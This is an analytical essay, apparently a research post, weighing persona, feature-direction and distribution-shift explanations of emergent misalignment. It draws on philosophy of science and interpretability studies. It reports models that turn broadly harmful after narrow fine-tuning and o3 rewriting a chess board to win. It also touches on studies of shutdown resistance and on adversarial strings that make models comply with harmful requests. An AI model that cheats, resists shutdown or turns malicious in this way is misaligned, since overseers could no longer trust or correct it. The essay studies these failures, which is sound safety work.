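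If bad character spreads widely from narrow data and good character often doesn't, the persona explanation could account for the difference. A good deed is weak evidence of good character because bad people do good deeds too. Suppose an honest programmer plants a hidden flaw in 0.1% of programs and a malicious one in 10%. One flawed program multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 100, while one clean program divides them by only 1.11, so it takes about 44 clean programs to cancel one flawed one.

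By the same arithmetic, it would take more than 260,000 clean programs to cancel the 6,000 flawed ones in the original study, yet OpenAI repaired its insecure-code model with 120. A supporter could reply that training gives recent examples more weight than Bayes' rule would, but that is another auxiliary assumption.

### When is bad acting a fair excuse?

When a model does something that no human character would do, Marks and colleagues can reply, as they did about 3 + 5 = 8, that it is portraying a character badly. They say such behaviour would count against their view only if it served some purpose other than portraying the character, as when an author gives the wrong boiling point for water to send a coded message. They add that the persona selection model predicts human-like intentions, and that the AI model's abilities limit how well it can carry them out.

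Like the assumptions Duhem described, this one is fair when separate evidence supports it, such as the model making the same mistake in every role it plays. Marks and colleagues also discuss strings of near-nonsense that make a model comply with harmful requests, and compare using them to getting an author drunk. Here too there is a separate reason to suspect a malfunction, because attackers find these strings by searching for any input that makes the model comply, regardless of what the words mean.

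Bad acting is a much weaker excuse for the inverted models. Choosing between two descriptions takes little skill, and the same starting model, after training on medical advice, chose the misaligned one almost every time, so it can evidently play a character who admits to being misaligned. Someone who blames bad acting has to say that training on legal advice, but not on medical advice, damaged this ability. If they have no evidence of such damage, their persona explanation no longer predicts that a model's self-description will match its behaviour. If a mismatch would have counted as bad acting, a match can't count as support, and the three coherent models are no longer evidence for the persona explanation.

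Costa and Vicente tried to measure damage to a model's ability to play characters, so researchers could give their questionnaire to all six of Weckauff and colleagues' models. If such damage explains the inverted models, they should be worse than the coherent ones at keeping assigned roles stable and distinct. There is already a hint of this. Stability fell by 66% to 88% in the models that Costa and Vicente trained on insecure code, but by only 38% to 47% in those they trained on medical, financial or sports advice. However, they trained the advice models with larger batches and, for the Qwen models, one-twentieth the learning rate, which could account for the difference.

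## Can looking inside the model settle what behaviour cannot?

Supporters of the persona explanation can make it fit almost any behaviour if they are allowed to add assumptions about how a model plays its character. Psychologists met a similar problem in the 1970s when they argued about what happens when people picture something. Some thought the mind stores a kind of picture, and others thought it stores propositions, which are abstract statements such as "the lamp is to the left of the door". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could never decide between them. Researchers who study language models can read and change the activations as well as observe behaviour, which puts them in a better position, but several groups have found that one network can fit many different accounts of what goes on inside it.

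### Pictures or propositions

A claim about how the mind stores information predicts almost nothing until someone adds the processes that use the information. In Anderson's scheme, *E* encodes a stimulus as a representation, *T* transforms one representation into another, and *D* turns the result into a response. Suppose one theory uses pictures, and *f* translates each picture into a set of propositions. If *f* never gives two pictures the same translation, and a computer could reverse it, a theory that uses propositions can copy the first one by setting

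*E*′ = *fE*, *T*′ = *fTf*⁻¹ and *D*′ = *Df*⁻¹,

where the operation on the right comes first. Running all three in order gives *Df*⁻¹*fTf*⁻¹*fE*. Each *f*⁻¹ cancels an *f*, which leaves *DTE*, so the response is the same. If each step of the copy also takes as long as the original step, reaction times match too.

In Anderson's example, people in an experiment saw a rotated letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, turns it a little at a time until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. On the rival theory, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines and their angles, and changes the angles a little at a time. With steps of 5 degrees, a letter turned by 90 degrees needs 18 steps on either theory, and one turned by 45 degrees needs 9.

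Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusion. Hayes-Roth objected to the assumption that a reversible translation links the states of the two theories. If the propositions leave out something the picture contains, there is no such translation. Hayes-Roth also denied that propositional theories deserve equal credit just because someone can make them fit results that support pictures.

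Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the propositional view, also rejected the argument. In *Rules and Representations* (1988), he called theories weakly equivalent if the mechanisms they describe give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if those mechanisms also go through the same internal steps. Suppose two theories predict the same reaction times, one from an equation and the other from the number of operations the mind performs. Psychologists would prefer the second. Pylyshyn added that a claim about internal steps can be true or false before anyone knows how to test it.

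That seems right, but it doesn't separate the two theories of letter rotation, since both derive the time from the number of steps. One could ask why a mind that stores an angle as a number would change it gradually instead of all at once. Anderson thought gradual change was no more arbitrary in one theory than in the other.

Anderson did allow that physiological data could settle the matter. If someone found a grid on the surface of the brain that matched the pictured object, he thought it would be unreasonable to doubt it. But he didn't expect to see such data. The evidence of the time was much less direct, suggesting that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones. Anderson pointed out that both halves could store propositions and differ only in the procedures they run.

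### Many circuits in one small network

In an artificial network, researchers can read every activation exactly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this is enough to single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". When both inputs are 1, the two intermediate results are both 1 in the first method and both 0 in the second. Reading the activations should therefore show which method the network uses.

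The researchers tried two common approaches. In the first, they looked for a *circuit*, a part of the network that can do the task alone, and then interpreted its neurons. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 readings across all 85 circuits.

The second approach starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results. Researchers check a candidate set of neurons with an *interchange intervention*, in which they run the network on two inputs and copy those neurons' activations from one run into the other. The output should change as the algorithm's output would if the corresponding intermediate result were copied. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way and found perfect matches for both, with 159 different mappings in total.

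As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on up to four tasks at once did reduce the number.

XOR has only four basic inputs, so different mechanisms can easily produce the same outputs on all of them. Testing a language model on its many possible prompts should rule out many more explanations, but a larger network also has more candidates. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models has to show why.

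### Mappings that do the work themselves

The results also depend on how complicated the mapping between activations and algorithm is allowed to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on complexity, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof makes fairly mild assumptions, chiefly that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can still lead to any output. Roughly, a flexible enough mapping can recover the input, run the algorithm, and produce activations that make the network give the right answer. Because the mapping runs the algorithm, the network can match it without containing it.

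They also showed this in practice with Pythia, a family of small language models. In the task, the model might be given a sentence saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, interchange interventions matched this algorithm 100% of the time, even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task.

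Two restrictions made the test more meaningful. The first was to allow only linear mappings, which can only rotate the activation space before picking out coordinates. These came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own performance. The second was to use test sentences with names that were not in the mapping's training data, and flexible mappings failed on these. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results but say they can't formally justify this. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also compute part of the answer themselves, and there is evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly.

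Someone who trains a complicated mapping to read a "malicious character" from a model's activations should try the same method on a network with random weights. If the method also detects the character there, the result comes from the mapping rather than the model.

### Features that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders reduce this freedom because researchers train them to reconstruct activations without specifying which features to learn. But the features they learn depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The autoencoders shared 42% of their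 features on a small Pythia model and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B.

Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so they weren't just noise. An older autoencoder design gave more consistent features.

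Two autoencoders can also work about equally well with different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token one but, by a strict measure, shared only 2% of its features with it. One trained on 50 million tokens shared 29%. The paper also proves that features will agree given enough data if all the best solutions contain the same features and certain other conditions hold. If the best solutions have different features, more data may not bring agreement.

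The disagreement may be less serious than it looks. Two surveyors could map the same field with grids turned 45 degrees from each other, and none of their axes would match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that many unstable features are like these axes. In a simulation with 100 known features, 20 shared just two dimensions. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly whatever the seed, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

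OpenAI's steering experiments show that its "toxic persona" feature can cause misbehaviour. A different seed wouldn't change that result, but it might have divided the same region into different features, so we shouldn't infer how many characters the model has from the number of features that cause misalignment. Comparing whole subspaces would be safer.

Steering vectors are similarly ambiguous, even for a researcher with full access to a layer. According to Venkatesh and Kurapath, one can add certain directions to a steering vector without changing the model's output. This is harmless if one only wants to steer the model, but it can mislead a researcher who copies or removes the part of an activation that lies along the vector, because the added directions affect the size of that part.

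### Using a pathway that the model does not use

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described such a case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), using a toy network with three hidden units. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0, but if it were active, twice its value would be added to the output. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. The output therefore always equals the input, and it comes entirely from the third unit.

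The table shows what happens when we run the network on an input of 1 and copy in activations from a run on an input of 5:

| What we copy | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The part along the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The first two units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Copying the part along (1, 1, 0) has the same effect as copying the third unit, although the third unit is perpendicular to that direction. The intervention takes information that the network never uses from the first unit and moves it into the second, which is normally inactive. Ablation, which removes the part along (1, 1, 0), changes (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0. A researcher who saw both results might wrongly conclude that the network relies on this direction.

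Makelov and colleagues suggest repeating the intervention without the disconnected part. In the toy network, this leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. Another check is to copy the whole set of units, as in the last row. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that, in the name task, copying one direction in a layer of a real language model reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure. But a direction that Makelov and colleagues had accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than copying everything, so a large effect alone can't show whether a direction is genuine.

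Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, is that an explanation found this way is still useful if it lets researchers predict and control the network. This is a good defence of using a direction to correct the misbehaviour, but a weaker defence of the feature-direction explanation, which is about what causes the misbehaviour when nobody intervenes.

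*Whose Effect Is It?* shows that checking whether an intervention moves the activations unusually far isn't enough to detect these cases, because the change along one direction is never larger than the whole difference between the two runs. In the toy network, the intervention moves the activations by about 2.8, while the two runs are about 5.7 apart.

How a researcher finds the direction matters more. A search for the largest effect can pick out a silent unit. Taking the difference between average activations avoids this, because a unit that is always 0 adds nothing to the difference. In the toy network, the difference between the two runs points along (1, 0, 1), which includes the third unit. Real networks rarely have completely silent units, so this protects only partly. Fine-tuning may also have activated a pathway that was silent in the starting model, so researchers should look for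 silent pathways in the fine-tuned model too.

### What the restrictions achieve

Allowing only simple mappings keeps the mapping from running the algorithm itself, but it doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found their thousands of explanations using simple rules for reading neurons as 0 or 1. Testing on new inputs removes mappings that only memorised their examples, but explanations that also agree on the new inputs would remain.

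Nadaf fixed a direction in advance and compared it with random ones. These steps make a chance result less likely, but they don't show what the direction represents. It could represent a malicious speaker or something that usually accompanies malicious speakers.

Anderson's argument also applies inside the model. If each position along a direction corresponded to exactly one share for the malicious character, researchers could translate the persona explanation into the feature-direction explanation and back, and measuring either quantity couldn't tell them apart. Researchers could look for a case where this correspondence fails. Suppose two prompts put the activations at the same position along the direction, but the assistant gives villainous answers in the first and reads out a villain's lines for a rehearsal in the second. If the model then gives cruel marriage advice after the first prompt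 and kind advice after the second, the position doesn't determine which character is answering. A supporter of the feature-direction explanation could add a second direction that distinguishes the prompts, but would have to find it and show that it works on new prompts.

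## Are the explanations rivals, or answers to different questions?

If someone asks why a car stopped at a junction, "the light was red" and "the brake pads gripped the discs" can both be right. Explanations of emergent misalignment may also answer different questions, in which case nobody has to choose between them. The persona explanation may describe what the model has become like, the feature-direction explanation may describe the mechanism behind that change, and the distribution-shift explanation may describe the situations in which it appears.

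### Levels of analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that we can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that approximate this solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr's example was a cash register. It does addition, so the order in which a cashier enters the items doesn't affect the total. We can know this without knowing how the machine represents numbers or whether it runs on gears or chips.

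*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI and shows that the computational level can yield surprising predictions. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, so the model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if the task doesn't depend on how common it is. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

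Ku and colleagues place Bayesian models at the computational level and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level. By that standard, the persona explanation in its Bayesian form is computational, and the feature-direction explanation is mostly about implementation. The distribution-shift explanation is harder to place. It links training data to behaviour without describing an ideal solution, but it measures distance in the activations. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), understanding a neural system requires all three levels.

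Explanations at different levels can still contradict each other. If a cash register gives a different total when the cashier enters the items in another order, it isn't doing addition. Similarly, if fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by the same amount on every prompt, the network can't be following a character who is much more harmful in some situations than in others. That finding about the mechanism would refute a claim about what it computes.

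### Why this and not that?

Bas van Fraassen held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, that a why-question always asks why one thing happened rather than certain alternatives. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this one and not that one, or why now and not before. The person asking also has a kind of answer in mind, such as a cause (what bent the conductor) or a function (what its shape is for), so two people can ask the same question and want different information.

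"Why is this model misaligned?" is ambiguous in the same way:

| Question | One answer | A competing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the model misbehave on this prompt and not on that one? | This prompt is closer to the training data. | This prompt gives a malicious character more scope for harm. |
| Why did training on bad code also change answers about marriage? | The kind of person who sabotages code also gives cruel advice. | Features for bad code and for harm happen to point in similar directions. |
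| Why did the same code do no such damage when users asked for it? | The request made the code innocent. | The request made the code less surprising, so training changed less. |
| By what mechanism does the model produce a harmful answer? | Training moved the activations along one direction. | Training changed the network in ways that no single direction captures. |

Some of the explanations are compatible because they answer different questions, such as "a malicious character would do both" and "the activations moved along a direction". But every row of the table still contains a disagreement. In the first row, it is between the persona and distribution-shift explanations.

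Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limit on what counts as a relevant answer. An astrologer could explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets, and say that "astral influence" was the kind of relevance the question assumed. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules this out, but that reply is little help when scientists disagree about what explains what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nearly any theory of explanation can let people choose their question. It is much more controversial to claim that their interests also determine which answer to that question counts as an explanation. Supporters of the three explanations can therefore end an argument by saying they had different questions in mind only if that is true.

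### Why training finds the broad solution

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues studied one of these questions, why the misbehaviour spreads instead of staying narrow. They showed that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and little else if training also penalises changes to its answers on other subjects, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The broad solution that ordinary training finds fitted the bad medical advice better than this narrow one did, for a change of the same size. It was also more robust to random noise and had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pre-training text.

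A toy example shows how the broad solution can need smaller weights. Suppose one feature has an activity of 1 on every request for advice, and another has an activity of 0.5 on medical requests and 0 elsewhere. Fine-tuning gives each feature a weight, and the log-odds of a bad answer rise by the sum of each weight times its feature's activity. Raising the log-odds by 4 on medical requests alone requires a weight of 8 on the medical feature. Weights of 3.2 on the general feature and 1.6 on the medical one also raise them by 4 on medical requests, and the length of this weight vector is only about 3.6, the smallest that achieves this. These weights also raise the log-odds of bad advice about marriage by 3.2, although the training data never mentioned marriage.

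Supporters of all three explanations can accept these measurements. On the persona explanation, the broad solution is easier to learn because people who give bad advice about everything are more common in human writing than people who are malicious only about medicine. On the feature-direction explanation, the two solutions are two directions. Supporters of distribution shift can point out that the narrow model needed a penalty on text from other subjects, which amounts to changing the training data.

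The explanations still differ on why training favours the broad solution. Marks and colleagues argue that training tends to reuse what a model already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. A model that can already simulate people can fit new data by adjusting which person it simulates. On the superposition account, overlap between features would be enough to explain the preference, whether or not that overlap reflects how traits go together in people. The measurements of size and stability fit either answer.

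### The case for keeping the high-level description

Even if the persona explanation leaves out the mechanism, it could describe something real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots that form five black bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, stating the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions at about 10 bits each takes far fewer.

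Dennett applied this to minds with an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could predict its behaviour by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out what move a good player would make. The chess prediction is riskier, since a stray cell might break the machine, but it takes far less work. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same sense as such patterns.

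The forum commenter who compared personas to "AlphaGo is good at Go" also thought the high-level claim safer to believe than any particular mechanism. That is true of the claim that a fine-tuned model often answers like a villain. However, "AlphaGo is good at Go" is safe partly because it contains so little information. It doesn't explain where the skill came from, whereas the persona explanation attributes the misbehaviour to characters learned in pre-training, which could be false even if the model clearly gives villainous answers. High-level claims can also mislead about particular cases. For example, someone who had watched GPT-4 count to 30 might have wrongly concluded that it was good at counting letters in general.

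We can turn Dennett's test into a score by counting the bits needed to record a model's results. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 questions. With no way to predict which ones, recording the results takes about 72 bits. Suppose the persona explanation splits the questions into 50 with a harmful-answer rate of 38% and 50 with a rate of 2%. Recording the results then takes about 55 bits. If distance from the training data splits the same questions into halves with rates of 30% and 10%, it takes about 68. Both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, and the persona pattern is the better one in this invented case. But each yes-or-no assumption that a supporter adds to fit the results adds a bit, so 17 of them would bring the persona explanation's total back to about 72.

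Dennett also considers two people who interpret the same woman differently, each predicting her behaviour well but making different mistakes. One might foresee a grave decision that the other misses, but be wrong about what she orders for dinner. If neither can improve by studying the other's successes, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs, in which case the choice between them is practical.

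Declaring such a tie for emergent misalignment would be premature, because researchers can intervene as well as predict. Dennett himself uses interventions. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning matters more than its lettering, so we should look for the cause in the passers-by's beliefs. Interventions on training data give less clear results. Changing the stated reason for insecure code made a large difference in OpenAI's models, as the persona explanation predicts, but so did changing the format in Li and colleagues' experiments.

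### The case against mentalistic language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn against describing models too readily in terms of beliefs and intentions. They compare research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words. Herbert Terrace had hoped for similar results with his own chimp, Nim, but when he went through the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign request for an orange. The researchers had not tested the more mundane explanation that apes sign more or less at random until they get a treat.

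Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in research on AI. In one study, models gave wrong answers to hazardous questions when told to, which might show only that models follow instructions. In other studies, researchers give a model two conflicting goals, one of which involves shutting itself down, and treat any wavering as resistance to shutdown. A model might waver just as much if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, but nobody would find that alarming.

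Mentalistic language can affect what researchers count as data. A study of models that cheat at chess included unexpected moves in its definition of a "hack" because a model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but the model might just have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the study's conclusion for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

The criticism about missing controls applies less to research on emergent misalignment, because the original study had two controls and later studies added others, such as placebo prompts and random directions. The warning about language applies more directly, because "the model became malicious" suggests a lasting motive, while researchers usually measured the share of answers that a judge model rated as harmful.

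Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor. They argue that we can't infer an actor's own desires, or behaviour outside the play, from a convincing performance as a gangster. Marks and colleagues would accept the point about desires, since they think it is reasonable to attribute goals to the Assistant, as one does to a character in a novel, but risky to attribute them to the underlying model. The two groups disagree about prediction. If the persona explanation is right, knowing the character should help predict answers in unscripted situations, so testing the model in new situations is more relevant to this dispute than arguing about the word "malicious".

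### Who is acting behind the persona?

Explanations of what lies behind the Assistant can differ much more in vocabulary than in what they predict. Marks and colleagues describe several. In one, the underlying model is a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals. In another, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals. There might also be a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. It might, for example, keep switching to whichever character holds a user's attention, even if no character has that aim. Other possibilities are an actor, another human-like character who plays the Assistant and may distort the part, or a narrative that carries the Assistant towards some ending.

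The coin-toss experiment seems well suited to choosing between these pictures. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message, it favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its pre-trained version typically showed no preference. In one version, heads meant Claude would calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant it would write a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time. Marks and colleagues tried 50 versions, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones and swapping the sides of the coin, so a general habit of writing "heads" can't explain the result.

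| Picture | How it could account for the result |
|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The underlying model has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. |
| Operating system | The Assistant's traits leak into other text that the model writes. |
| Narrative | The model has learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way. |
| Actor | The actor's own preferences show through in the user's message. |
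| Router | The router has learned to favour continuations that suit the Assistant. |

Marks and colleagues give the shoggoth, operating-system and narrative accounts. The other two are easy to supply, which is part of the problem. Only a strict version of the operating-system picture, in which the model remains a pure predictor of text, made a definite prediction. It predicted roughly equal chances, which was wrong, but the result is compatible with the looser version, in which traits leak.

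Another observation counts against a strong version of the shoggoth. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. A shoggoth with its own aims might have shown some sign of them outside the chat. But it might also have hidden them, and if it always hides them, the model would behave just as it would with no shoggoth. Marks and colleagues conclude that such observations give little evidence about which picture is right.

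More specific versions of these explanations could make different predictions. Suppose a story describes a coin toss that decides which of two harmless tasks a human clerk must do, one that Claude tends to like and one that it tends to avoid. If the model favours stories that go well for the Assistant, it should give the two outcomes about equal probability, because the Assistant isn't in the story. If the Assistant's preferences affect everything the model writes, the task Claude likes should still be the more likely outcome. Using harmless tasks would also test whether post-training just taught the model to steer any text away from dangerous content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this elsewhere, and always changed the subject when given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting.

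### Choosing a vocabulary when no test decides

When two descriptions make the same predictions, there can still be good reasons to prefer one, the simplest being that it is more economical. "Closer to the training data" is enough to describe the return of a habit such as writing in capital letters, and describing a character would add nothing. But if a model learns archaic bird names and then says there are 38 US states, "it writes like someone from the nineteenth century" is shorter than a list of the facts it now gets wrong.

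A vocabulary can also help researchers think of experiments. Thinking about characters led researchers to change the stated reason for the training answers and to ask models about themselves. Thinking about distance led them to make predictions before the harmful training began, and thinking about directions led them to remove part of the activations during training. These experiments are informative even to people who reject the vocabulary behind them.

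For developers, the most important thing about a vocabulary is the false conclusions they might draw from it. A developer who pictures the model as a villain may expect it to admit to being one, but three of Weckauff and colleagues' six models gave harmful answers and still chose the description of a well-behaved AI. One who thinks only of distance may assume that unfamiliar prompts are safe. One who thinks of a single direction may stop looking after removing it, but most of the misalignment in Nadaf's model remained when the direction was removed after training. Developers can guard against these mistakes by also running the tests that seem unnecessary under their preferred vocabulary.
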